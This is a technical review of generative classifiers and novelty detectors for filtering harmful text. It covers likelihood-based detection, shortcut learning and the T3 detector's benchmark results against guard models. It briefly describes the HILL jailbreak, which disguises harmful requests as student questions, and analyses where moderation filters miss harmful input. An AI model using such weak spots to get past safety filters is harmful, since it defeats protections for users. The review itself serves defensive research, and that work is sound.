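In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li and colleagues (a different team from the critics of out-of-distribution detectors) turn an ordinary language model into a classifier by replacing the start token that normally opens every text with a token for the text's label. They otherwise train the model as usual. The five-label classifier would need five of these tokens and would run each new text through the model once with each. Each run gives the text's total log-probability given that label, log p(x | y). The classifier then adds the logarithm of the label's prior, log p(y), and chooses the label with the highest sum.

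The label token changes the probability the model assigns to the words that follow. The word "the" may be about equally probable after every label token, so it hardly affects the decision. If "stab" is 20 times as probable after the violence token as after the safe token, it raises the violence score by log 20, or about 3, relative to the safe score.

These classifiers need a lot of computation mainly because they require one run per label. A service that used the 12 MLCommons hazards plus "safe" would need 13 runs for every message. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative or Discriminative?* that the runs can be done at the same time, but this only removes the delay and doesn't reduce the computation. Each run also takes a lot of computation, because the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position, while a discriminative classifier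 calculates a handful of label scores once.

In *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017) compared the training times of generative and discriminative classifiers, both built from an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text one word at a time. Training on 115,000 texts took about two hours for the generative classifier and 20 minutes for the discriminative one. On 1.4 million texts, it took two days and six hours respectively.

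Moving the label token to the end of the text reduces the number of runs to one, because the model can process the message once and then predict the label. But a model trained this way learns p(x) for the text and then p(y | x) for the label, so its classification is discriminative. Llama Guard 3 also predicts its label after the text.

### A confident verdict on an unfamiliar text

A generative classifier is still closed-set. Suppose it has two labels, safe and harmful, with priors of 0.95 and 0.05. Someone asks for help running an illegal gambling site, in a message full of the trade's jargon, and the model gives these scores:

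- log p(x | safe) = −60
- log p(x | harmful) = −66

The text gives "safe" a lead of 6, and the priors add log(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94. The total lead of 8.94 makes "safe" about 7,700 times as probable as "harmful", so the classifier gives "safe" a probability of more than 99.9%.

The same two scores also give the total likelihood of the text:

log p(x) = log(0.95 · e⁻⁶⁰ + 0.05 · e⁻⁶⁶) ≈ −60.05

If safe texts of that length score about −45 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, the request is nearly 3.8 standard deviations below the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, fewer than one safe text in 10,000 would score so low. The classifier gives a near-certain label to a text that is very unlike its training data.

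An operator who sees only the verdict would miss this, because the verdict would have been just as certain if both scores had been 15 points higher and the request had looked ordinary. Only the total likelihood can signal novelty, and it doesn't measure harm, since the Roman fire chief's speech might also score −60. It can also miss a novel hazard, because plain likelihood depends heavily on surface wording. The same gambling request in ordinary business English might score −47, half a standard deviation below average.

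Yogatama and colleagues tried using the total likelihood, p(x), to detect a new class. They trained a generative classifier on three of the four topics in a collection of news articles, then calculated p(x) for test articles on all four. Articles on the missing topic tended to score lower. They showed this with plots for two missing topics but gave no detection rates, so it isn't clear how many articles a threshold would have caught.

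Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, tested the idea on requests to a digital assistant. Annotators looked at examples of every kind of request the assistant could handle, then wrote about 4,500 requests that it couldn't, such as to send someone money or make coffee. The total likelihood of a generative classifier detected these requests better than several earlier methods, including the maximum softmax probability. But separating them well from the requests the assistant could handle required dividing that likelihood by the likelihood from a second model, trained on sentences with some words randomly replaced.

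This test is closer to the problem of novel hazards than most tests of generative classifiers, because the new requests belong to categories the classifier has no label for. But telling an illegal gambling business from a legal one is much harder than telling a request to make coffee from the requests an assistant already handles.

### Learning from few examples

Generative text classifiers are much older than neural language models. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) describes naive Bayes as an early and widely used example. Naive Bayes assumes that the words in a text are independent once the label is known, so p(x | y) is the product of the words' probabilities under that label.

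*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares naive Bayes with its discriminative counterpart, logistic regression, which learns a weight for each word by training to predict the label. Ng and Jordan proved that with unlimited training data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes. With limited data, naive Bayes can be better because it approaches its own final error rate much faster. The number of examples it needs can grow with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas logistic regression may need a number proportional to the number of features.

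Naive Bayes estimates each word's probability separately, by counting. The chance that any one estimate is badly wrong falls exponentially as examples are added, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Going from 1,000 words to a million only doubles that logarithm.

Ng and Jordan show that the conditions for this fast learning can hold when the label affects the frequency of a large share of the features. That is doubtful for harmful text, since most of the words in a threat also appear in harmless messages. Xue and Titterington (2008) ran their own experiments and simulations in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"* and concluded that the two-stage pattern may not be reliable.

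Generative neural text classifiers are often more accurate than discriminative ones when training data is scarce, but less accurate when it is plentiful. On all six of Yogatama and colleagues' datasets, the discriminative LSTM was more accurate when trained on all the data, by 92.1% to 90.7% on news topics and by 59.6% to 52.7% on five-level ratings in Yelp reviews. With between 5 and 1,000 examples per class, the generative LSTM was more accurate in almost every case on five of the six. Ding and Gimpel (2019) found much the same in *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification*, with the discriminative classifier tending to become more accurate at around 5,000 to 10,000 examples per class.

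This could be useful soon after a hazard comes to light, when a developer might have only 100 examples of it. Generative classifiers are also easier to extend. Yogatama and colleagues introduced labels one at a time, training only on examples of the newest label. The discriminative model learned to give every text the newest label, and its accuracy fell to 40.5% on a dataset with four labels and 8.3% on one with 14. The generative models reached about 90% and 95%. In one version, the researchers froze the shared language model and learned just two sets of numbers for each new label. An operator who had discovered the gambling problem could add a gambling label in the same way, without retraining on the old data.

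In another experiment, they hid a class completely but gave both models a numerical representation of its name, taken from a separate model of word meanings. The discriminative model never predicted the hidden class. The generative model was usually right when it predicted that class, but it found only about 1% of the examples.

The researchers then let the generative model train on its own guesses. After this training, it found 83% of sports articles when sports was the hidden class in one news collection, but only 0.7% of finance articles when finance was hidden in another. Someone still had to know that the hidden class existed and what to call it, so the experiment is more like detecting a listed hazard that has no examples than detecting one that nobody foresaw.

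### Shortcuts and under-represented groups

The strongest recent evidence for generative classifiers on harmful text comes from Li and colleagues, who used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. A classifier can label most of these comments correctly and still do badly on, for example, toxic comments about Black people. The standard way to measure this is worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group when comments are grouped by label and by the identity mentioned.

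The table gives the percentage of comments each classifier labelled correctly. The first three rows come from the same transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with the same number of parameters. The other two come from an encoder, a transformer design common for classification.

| Classifier | What it learned | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
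| Matched transformer | p(y \| x) | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Matched transformer | p(x), then p(y \| x) | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| Matched transformer | p(x \| y) | 79.8 | 61.4 |
| Encoder, ordinary training | p(y \| x) | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| Encoder, equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments | p(y \| x) | 90.1 | 58.1 |

In the matched comparison, modelling the text of each class raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points but also raised the overall error rate from 8.6% to 20.2%. Most of the accuracy gain disappears in a comparison with a better discriminative classifier, the encoder trained on balanced classes, which was only about 3 points behind on the worst group and 10 points ahead on average. Few operators would accept ten more mistakes in every 100 comments for a 3-point gain on the worst group.

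Li and colleagues think the difference arises once a classifier has found a shortcut that works. Suppose swear words identify most of the toxic comments. A discriminative classifier soon labels those comments correctly and with high confidence, so its loss on them is close to zero. The gradient, which is used to update the model during training, also nearly vanishes, so the model learns little about subtler signs of toxicity. A generative classifier keeps learning because it can always predict the words of a comment a little better.

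They tested this by measuring the size of the gradient on individual comments, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the discriminative model, the majority's gradient quickly vanished, while the minority's started high and then decayed. In the generative model, the gradient was about the same size for both groups and grew slightly during training. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Much of a generative model's gradient comes from predicting words that have nothing to do with toxicity, so a large gradient doesn't necessarily mean the model is learning more about toxicity.

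The benefit seems to depend on modelling the text separately for each label, rather than on better general features gained from learning to predict text. When Li and colleagues moved the label token to the end, so that the model learned to predict the whole comment and then its label, worst-group accuracy did not improve (second row of the table). Guard models that read a message and then write a verdict also put the label last. But they start from language models pre-trained on vastly more text, which may help them in ways that this experiment, with small models trained from scratch, could not show.

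To find out when generative classifiers have the advantage, the team built an artificial problem with two classes, −1 and +1, and three kinds of feature:

- A core feature that follows a bell curve centred on the correct label. Its standard deviation, σ, was 0.15, small enough for this feature alone to separate the classes perfectly.
- A shortcut feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time.
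- 1,024 noise features unrelated to the label.

They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a simple generative classifier. LDA fits a bell curve to each class, using class centres and a shared covariance matrix, as the Mahalanobis distance does. The two were about equally accurate overall. LDA was just as accurate on examples where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label. It gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on it until it had been trained on thousands.

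When the researchers raised σ to 0.6, the result reversed, and LDA did worse than logistic regression both overall and on the minority examples. The formula for LDA's weights helps to explain why. With unlimited data, the weight on each feature is the difference between its averages in the two classes, divided by its variance within a class. If the shortcut takes the values −1 and +1, the weights are:

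| | Core feature | Shortcut | Shortcut weight as a share of core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.15 | 2 / 0.0225 = 88.9 | 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4 | 5% |
| σ = 0.6 | 2 / 0.36 = 5.6 | 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4 | 80% |

LDA gives the most weight to whichever feature goes with the label most consistently. This protects it from shortcuts as long as the real signal is more consistent. In harmful text the real signal is often noisy, because whether a comment is toxic can depend on sarcasm, context or who is speaking.

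The CivilComments results are weak evidence about novel hazards. The training data included toxic comments about every group, though some were rare. Better worst-group accuracy means that a classifier recognises toxicity in more of the places where it occurs. The gambling request isn't toxic, so even a classifier that detected toxicity perfectly would pass it.

### Model size and the amount of data

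Kasa and colleagues, a team at Amazon, ran a much larger comparison. They trained five kinds of classifier from scratch on nine datasets, with seven amounts of training data, three model sizes and three random seeds, which makes 2,835 runs. The five kinds were:

- an ordinary discriminative encoder;
- the autoregressive classifier described above, with the label token first;
- the same model with the label at the end;
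- a masked language model, which learns to fill in blanked-out words and then fills in a blank where the label should be;
- a diffusion model, which learns to restore texts from versions with more and more words blanked out, and restores the label in the same way.

The best choice depended on both the size of the model and the amount of data.

| Model size | Best with little data | Best with plenty of data |
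|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | None (all close to guessing) | Encoder |
| 6 layers | Diffusion | Encoder overtakes diffusion |
| 12 layers | Autoregressive and diffusion | Masked language model |

These results give an operator with many thousands of labelled messages no reason to choose the autoregressive classifier, which did best only when a large model had few examples. The masked and diffusion models look better, but in this study they only filled in a label, which gives no total likelihood to use as a signal of novelty.

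The encoder also gave the most dependable probabilities. On a dataset of film review sentences with five ratings, it was well calibrated at every training-set size, while the masked language model needed a lot of data to match it. With little data, the 12-layer autoregressive classifier was better calibrated than the version with the label at the end on seven of the nine datasets. Larger models were not better calibrated and were sometimes worse. Long texts are a particular problem for generative classifiers because small differences between labels add up over hundreds of tokens and can push the final probability close to 0 or 1.

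Kasa and colleagues then damaged the test texts, either by deleting random tokens or by replacing them with other random tokens. They recorded how much damage it took to lower each classifier's F1 by 10%. A higher figure means a more robust classifier. These are the results for the 12-layer models:

| Classifier | Tokens deleted | Tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Autoregressive, label first | 37.8% | 28.9% |
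| Autoregressive, label last | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Masked language model | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |

The autoregressive classifier was less robust than the encoder to both kinds of damage. This doesn't contradict the CivilComments results, since random damage is a different problem from a misleading shortcut. This weakness matters for moderation because people often misspell or break up words to get past filters.

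Compression may make the problem worse. Storing a model's numbers with fewer bits reduces the computation needed for one run per label. But in *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers*, Rahaman, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that after this compression, generative classifiers were more sensitive to noisy input than discriminative ones, especially with very few bits.

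Only one of the nine datasets in the Amazon study involves harmful text. It contains about 25,000 tweets labelled hate speech, offensive or neutral. The test data always came from the same source as the training data and had the same labels, and Kasa and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold when the data change.

### Tests on harmful text

Some researchers have used language models of this kind directly as harm detectors. In *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, Wang and Chang (2022) did this without any training. They instructed GPT-2, an early language model, to write a text containing toxic content, and measured the probability it then assigned to a social media post. They repeated this with an instruction to write a text without toxic content, and labelled the post according to which instruction gave it the higher probability.

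The results were close to guessing, which would give an average F1 of 0.50 across the two labels. The generative method scored 0.54, 0.54 and 0.48 on three datasets, and asking GPT-2 a yes/no question about each post scored 0.55, 0.50 and 0.53. Adding a few unlabelled posts from the same dataset as examples raised the generative method's scores to 0.60, 0.57 and 0.57. On one dataset, replacing the term "hatespeech" in the instruction with a description of racial slurs and insults raised the score from 0.43 to 0.54.

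GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the generative method improved with model size, so these scores probably understate what the method could do now. The method is attractive because a label is only a description. An operator could add "a request for help with illegal gambling" without collecting any examples, but would still have to anticipate that kind of request.

In *Perplexed by Quality* (2022), Jansen, Tong and colleagues trained a simple language model only on harmful text, about 24,000 web pages marked as adult content, and flagged any page that the model predicted well. Its F1 was between 94% and 99%, depending on the threshold. Two discriminative classifiers that they had trained on tweets did far worse on web text, flagging 75% and 79% of a one-gigabyte sample in which only 23 documents carried a harmful label. The language model flagged 1% or less of the same sample.

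The high F1 scores are less impressive than they look. The harmless test pages, some of them from Wikipedia and a collection of emails, came from different sources than the adult pages, so the model may partly have learned to recognise ordinary web pages. The design also can't catch a novel hazard unless it resembles a known one. For example, a model of adult content would give the gambling request a low probability, so the classifier would let it through.

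No published work appears to test a class-conditional language model on harm categories left out of its training data. The experiment would be easy to run, because Islam and Surdeanu have already done it with a discriminative guard model. Someone could train a generative classifier on the same prompts with the same four topics removed, then report how often it labels the missing topics unsafe, how many safe prompts it wrongly flags, and whether the total likelihood identifies the missing topics.

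The result is hard to predict. A model trained on many kinds of unsafe request might learn what they have in common, such as asking how to avoid being caught, and so assign a gambling request a higher probability after the unsafe token. But safe messages cover far more subjects than unsafe ones, so the model will have been trained on more varied text after the safe token. It may therefore assign a request about an unfamiliar subject a higher probability after the safe token.

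## Flagging whatever does not resemble known safe text

Classifiers that sort text into safe and harmful usually learn from examples of both. A service with plenty of accepted messages could instead train a detector on those alone and flag anything that looks different, which statisticians call novelty detection. The approach is attractive for unforeseen hazards because nobody has to think of a particular hazard, such as gambling, in advance. But it only works if the detector classifies gambling requests as unusual and harmless messages as normal.

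### Flagging text with a low probability

The simplest novelty detector is a model of p(x), the probability of a text among the accepted ones. Christopher Bishop proposed using density in this way in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). With a language model, the steps are:

1. Train the model only on accepted messages.
2. Calculate log p(x) for some accepted messages kept out of training, and divide each by the number of tokens so that long messages don't score low just for being long.
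3. Set the threshold so that 5% of these messages fall below it.
4. Flag any new message that scores below the threshold.

Step 3 fixes the false-alarm rate on familiar traffic at 5% without any harmful examples, but the operator still does not know how many harmful messages the detector will catch.

The method assumes that strange inputs have low probability, and when inputs have many dimensions this can be badly wrong. Take a standard Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, where each sample is a list of 1,024 independent numbers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The log-density of a sample depends only on its distance r from the centre:

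log p(x) = −512 · log(2π) − r²/2

Here r² is the sum of 1,024 squares that average 1, so it is usually close to 1,024 and r is close to 32. The standard deviation of r is only about 0.7, so almost every sample lies between 30 and 34. A point at distance 20 is about 17 standard deviations below the average and would in practice never be drawn. Yet its log-density is higher than an ordinary sample's by (1,024 − 400)/2 = 312. A detector that flags low densities would give this point a better score than any real sample.

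Samples rarely fall in the dense region because its volume is so small. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows with r¹⁰²³, so a shell at distance 32 has about e⁴⁸¹ times the volume of an equally thin one at distance 20. The density at 32 is lower by a factor of e³¹², so the outer shell is still e¹⁶⁹ times as likely to contain a sample. The region where nearly all samples fall is called the typical set. Here it is a hollow sphere that excludes the point of highest density.

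Text can behave in the same way once a model turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, computed 1,024-number embeddings for 10,000 safe prompts. The embeddings' distances from their average closely matched those that theory predicts for a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian.

Nalisnick and colleagues had already found a similar problem in deep generative models of images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), they trained several kinds of model on small photos of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the kind of photo they were trained on.

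Language models have a comparable weakness. A message that repeats one ordinary sentence fifty times is very odd, but after the first few copies the model predicts the rest almost perfectly. The message therefore gets a higher probability per token than most normal messages, and a detector that flags low-probability text misses it.

### Typicality and likelihood ratios

A second 2019 paper by Nalisnick and colleagues, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposes flagging scores that are too high as well as scores that are too low. The test compares an input's log-probability with the average for the training distribution. In the Gaussian example, the log-density of real samples has a standard deviation of about 23, so the test flags the point at distance 20, which is nearly 14 standard deviations above average.

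A typicality test does little to catch the gambling request. Suppose again that safe texts of a given length have an average log-probability of −45 and a standard deviation of 4. With a margin of two standard deviations, the test flags a jargon-filled version of the request at −60, as a plain density threshold would. It also flags a repetitive message at −30, which a density threshold would miss because the message is so easy to predict. The version in ordinary business English, at −47, still passes because its log-probability is close to the average.

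A second repair, the likelihood ratio, compares a text's probability under two models. Ren, Liu and colleagues introduced it for deep generative models in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). Rare words and awkward grammar are hard for any model to predict, so they lower a text's probability whether or not it resembles the accepted traffic. Dividing by the probability under a second, background model removes much of this effect. Gangal and colleagues used a ratio of this kind in their digital assistant test.

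*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the general base model from which a company's model was fine-tuned as the background model. An input's score is its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under the base model, and a low score suggests that the input is unfamiliar. For example, if a bank fine-tuned a model on messages it had accepted, a low score would suggest that a new message is unlike those.

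| Message | Fine-tuned model | Base model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about how banks detect illegal flows of money | −40 | −52 | +12 |
| Gambling request in ordinary business English | −47 | −49 | +2 |
| Roman fire chief's speech | −60 | −61 | +1 |

The fine-tuned model's probability alone places the gambling request closer to the bank question than to the fire chief's speech. The difference between the scores before and after fine-tuning places it closer to the speech, because fine-tuning made the bank question much easier to predict and barely changed the other two. A threshold of +5 on this difference would flag the gambling request, but it would also wrongly flag the speech.

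The example works because the bank's customers write about a narrow range of subjects. If the accepted traffic came from a general chatbot, it would include many questions about payments, websites and regulators, and fine-tuning on it would probably raise the gambling request's probability too. Ganguly and colleagues also object that running two large models for every message takes a lot of compute, and that the base model has to give sensible probabilities to whatever anomalies turn up.

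### Why a better model can be a worse detector

In their critique of out-of-distribution detectors, Li and colleagues argue that p(x) has a more basic problem than giving some unusual inputs high scores. An operator wants to know how likely an input is to have come from another source. By Bayes' rule, that depends on the input's probability under both the other source and the familiar one, but p(x) gives only the latter.

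A model that fits familiar data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In an example where each input is a single number, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly gives −2 and 2 the same density, so it treats them as equally suspicious, although −2 is about 400 times as probable under the familiar curve as under the unfamiliar one. A model whose curve is centred far to the left fits the familiar data terribly, but its density falls steadily as the numbers increase, so it correctly treats larger numbers as more suspicious. The AUROC rises from 0.855 for the perfect model towards 0.921 as the second model's curve moves further left and its fit gets worse without limit.

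In real models too, a better fit to known data can make detection of unfamiliar inputs worse. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class of image features from a standard network, then deliberately worsened the fit by simplifying the covariance matrix in steps. Detection of unfamiliar images improved at every step. They also trained generative models of different sizes on photos of celebrities and tested them on photos of animals and vehicles. Detection improved as the models assigned higher likelihood to new celebrity photos, but only up to a point, after which it got worse. A modern diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting unfamiliar photos of plants and animals but failed badly on close-ups of textures. It could often reconstruct the textures accurately from noisy versions, even though it had never trained on them.

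Another objection is that a density model's ratings depend on how finely it divides up its data. If a collection has 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats overall, a model that learns the frequency of every breed will rate any dog as about 100 times less probable than any cat. This difference doesn't help an operator detect other animals. Similarly, if half the messages to a chatbot were near-identical requests to summarise a document and the other half were questions about thousands of subjects, a density model would rate every question as more suspicious than the requests.

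Li and colleagues conclude that a detector should model a coarser description of the input, one that keeps the differences that matter and drops the rest. That description is hard to choose before the unfamiliar inputs arrive. A typicality test requires the same choice, because an input can look normal by one measure and abnormal by another. In the Gaussian example, the centre looks abnormal by its distance, which is 0 when samples usually lie at about 32, but normal by the average of its 1,024 numbers, which is 0. A point with every number equal to 1 has a normal distance of exactly 32, but its average of 1 is abnormal, because the averages of real samples have a standard deviation of only 1/32.

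### How Trust The Typical works

Ganguly and colleagues' detector, T3, is the most thorough recent attempt to build a harm filter from safe text alone. It describes each prompt by how it sits among known safe prompts, and models that description instead of the text. The steps are:

1. Collect about 40,000 safe prompts. The main part of the paper lists three public collections of instructions and questions written for chatbots: Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. An appendix adds a fourth, Anthropic's hh-rlhf.
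2. Run each prompt through three text encoders, models that turn text into embeddings, and scale every embedding to length 1.
3. Around each safe prompt, draw a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest safe neighbour. Around each new prompt, draw a ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test.
4. For each encoder, calculate the four measures in the table below, which gives 12 numbers per prompt.
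5. Fit a model to the 12 numbers of safe prompts. One version of T3 uses a Gaussian mixture, which describes them as a blend of bell curves. The other uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of them.
6. Flag a new prompt if its 12 numbers fit this model badly.

| Measure | What it records about a new prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt is inside at least one safe prompt's ball, otherwise 0 |
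| Density | The number of safe prompts' balls that contain it, divided by k times the number of safe prompts |
| Recall | The share of all safe prompts that are inside the new prompt's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if at least one safe prompt is inside the new prompt's ball, otherwise 0 |

These meanings of precision and recall are unrelated to the usual ones for classifiers.

Suppose embeddings are points on a line, k is 1, and four safe prompts are at 1, 2, 3 and 4, so each of their balls has a radius of 1. Three new prompts arrive together, at 2.6, 9 and 9.5. The prompt at 2.6 is inside the balls around 2 and 3, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/4. Its nearest neighbour among the new prompts is 6.4 away, so its own ball contains all four safe prompts, and its recall and coverage are both 1. The prompt at 9 is outside every safe ball. Its own ball has a radius of 0.5 and contains no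 safe prompts, so all four measures are 0.

If the prompt at 9.5 hadn't been in the batch, the ball around 9 would have stretched to 2.6 and included the safe prompts at 3 and 4. The message at 9 would then have had a recall of 0.5 and a coverage of 1, even though it was unchanged. Two of T3's four measures therefore depend on which other messages are in the batch.

That matters because a benchmark supplies hundreds or thousands of harmful texts from one collection, which are likely to be close to one another, while a service might receive a single gambling request among ordinary messages. Ganguly and colleagues tested a version of T3 without recall and coverage on four test sets. Its AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.97, compared with at least 0.997 for the full version, and the error rate they report as FPR@95 rose from less than 2% to between 21% and 35%. The shorter version is probably a better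 guide to T3's performance on messages that arrive one at a time. Neighbouring messages can also distort the full version's scores, since a sudden wave of harmless questions about a new game would make each one look more unusual.

### T3's best and worst results

T3's headline result, using the one-class SVM, is an AUROC of 0.994 and a reported FPR@95 of 2.0% on OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets. DuoGuard, a small guard model trained on harmful examples, had an AUROC of 0.827 and an FPR@95 of 75.2%.

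Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 in the usual way, as a share of the safe prompts, but their figures don't fit that definition. One test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, gave 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but matches no whole number out of 250. Another, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, gave 22.17%, which is 133 out of 600 and again matches no whole number of safe prompts. The figures are almost certainly the share of harmful texts that a detector missed when its threshold wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones. Read this way, T3 missed 2% of the offensive tweets at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is still an excellent result.

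The table gives results for the one-class SVM version on nine test sets, with two trained guard models for comparison.

| Test set | Harmful texts | T3 AUROC | Harmful texts T3 missed | DuoGuard AUROC | PolyGuard AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Tweets | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.827 | 0.783 |
| CivilComments | Online comments | 0.968 | 17.2% | 0.879 | 0.790 |
| HR policy violations | Workplace texts | 0.998 | 0.4% | 0.636 | 0.420 |
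| Code policy violations | Programming texts | 0.995 | 1.0% | 0.536 | 0.553 |
| AdvBench | Instructions to a chatbot | 0.958 | 17.3% | 0.824 | 0.867 |
| HarmBench | Requests to a chatbot | 0.810 | 58.5% | 0.801 | 0.860 |
| MaliciousInstruct | Requests to a chatbot | 0.759 | 68.0% | 0.775 | 0.850 |
| BeaverTails | Questions to a chatbot | 0.608 | 87.6% | 0.853 | 0.807 |
| XSTest | Short questions to a chatbot | 0.580 | 87.6% | 0.842 | 0.801 |

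T3 did best on tweets, comments and specialised documents, and worst on harmful questions written in the same form as its safe prompts. On BeaverTails and XSTest, even the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 did better than the SVM version of T3, with AUROCs of 0.714 and 0.784. The Gaussian mixture version scored somewhat higher than the SVM on these two sets, at 0.728 and 0.679, but lower on HarmBench and several others. An operator without harmful examples cannot tell which version to use.

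T3 scored 0.958 on AdvBench, an apparent exception because the dataset consists of instructions to a chatbot. The score may be high because many of the prompts are short commands that closely resemble one another, and T3's recall and coverage measures are very sensitive to clusters of similar texts.

The guard models score low on tweets partly because a rude tweet often matches none of the hazards on their lists. Perspective API, a moderation service designed to score online comments for toxicity, did much better. It reached 0.971 on CivilComments, slightly ahead of T3.

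T3 clearly improves on simpler ways of measuring distance from safe text. Ganguly and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance directly to text embeddings and got AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.73 on the six sets of tweets and comments. On requests to a chatbot, the AUROCs were mostly far below 0.5, including 0.27 on AdvBench, 0.25 on BeaverTails and 0.23 on XSTest. So the harmful requests were usually closer to the centre of the safe data than the safe prompts were, like the point at distance 20 in the Gaussian example. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.77 on XSTest but lower it to 0.27 on OffensEval. A detector based on the distance to the nearest safe examples did better on tweets and comments, with AUROCs of about 0.77 to 0.84, but got 0.22 on BeaverTails.

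T3 also seems sensitive to the choice of encoder. When Ganguly and colleagues repeated the tweet and comment tests with larger embedding models (4 and 8 billion parameters), the simpler detectors mostly improved a little and T3 got worse. On OffensEval, its AUROC fell from 0.994 to about 0.90, and the share of offensive tweets it missed rose from 2% to about 40%. T3 still beat the simpler methods, which Ganguly and colleagues present as evidence that its advantage doesn't depend on the encoder, but an operator who upgraded the encoder would miss many more offensive tweets.

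### Harmful, or just from somewhere else

In most of these tests, the safe texts were chatbot prompts and the harmful texts came from other sources. Tweets, whether offensive or not, differ from chatbot prompts in length, spelling, hashtags and purpose, so a detector could get an excellent score on OffensEval by recognising tweets.

The obvious control is to run the detector on harmless texts from the same source, such as the many non-toxic comments in CivilComments. If T3 scored most of these as familiar and the toxic ones as unfamiliar, that would be good evidence that it detects toxicity. If it scored both as unfamiliar, it would be detecting online comments in general. Ganguly and colleagues report no such comparison for the tweets or comments.

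The closest thing to one is their test on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, meaning a system's tendency to reject harmless requests that only sound dangerous. The researchers fitted T3 on 3,500 of the benchmark's safe prompts, then tested it on 1,500 other safe prompts and 600 toxic ones from the same benchmark. T3 therefore could not score well by recognising where a prompt came from, except to the extent that the benchmark's creators wrote the safe and toxic prompts differently.

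| Detector | AUROC | Toxic prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| T3, one-class SVM | 0.934 | 25.2% |
| T3, Gaussian mixture | 0.911 | 22.2% |
| DuoGuard | 0.931 | 43.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 0.891 | 14.8% |

T3 did well, though without the huge margins it had on tweets, and it had trained on prompts from the benchmark, an advantage the guard models lacked. The result suggests that an operator with several thousand safe prompts very like its real traffic could build a useful filter. It doesn't show how a T3 fitted on the general mixture would handle OR-Bench's harmless but alarming questions, which is the situation a service faces when it meets a new kind of harmless request. Ganguly and colleagues say T3 reduces over-refusals on this benchmark by 75%, but if their FPR@95 figures count missed harmful prompts, those figures do not measure over-refusal.

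In another test with a single source, Ganguly and colleagues used the hh-rlhf collection, which contains pairs of chatbot replies, one that a human preferred and one that they rejected. They fitted T3 on the preferred replies and tried to detect the rejected ones, but neither T3 nor any other method got an AUROC much above 0.5, the level of chance. This is weak evidence against T3, because the rejected reply is often only slightly worse, and the preferred replies already contain profanity and other toxic content. Still, the detector treats whatever is in its reference set as normal. The appendix lists the same collection among the sources for T3's general safe data.

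WildGuardMix could have provided a better control, because it includes harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. But the researchers counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled harmful or written in that style, and took their safe examples from the general mixture. T3 scored 0.888 on the human-labelled part, partly by flagging prompts that the annotators considered harmless.

The test on HILL attacks also lacks a control. HILL is a jailbreak that disguises a harmful request as a student's question, such as asking for an explanation of a chemical reaction for a chemistry course. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 at separating 46 of these prompts from 250 ordinary ones from Dolly, which Ganguly and colleagues see as a sign that it can detect disguised harm. But the result could equally come from detecting the disguise, because the test included no matching harmless student questions. T3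 might give a chemistry student's innocent question in the same form the same score as an attack.

The near-perfect results on code and workplace violations raise the same doubt. The harmful examples were about programming or human resources, while the safe ones came from the general mixture. Whether T3 would flag harmless code or an ordinary question about parental leave depends on how well that mixture covers those subjects. It includes some programming and office tasks, so T3 might accept simple questions but flag a long, specialised one. Another test in the paper suggests that a change of subject can be enough for text to be flagged. When researchers defined maths problems as safe and philosophy, literature or cooking as unfamiliar, nearly all the detectors separated them almost perfectly. That is useful for a maths tutor that should refuse to discuss anything else, but the unfamiliar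 subjects were no more harmful than maths.

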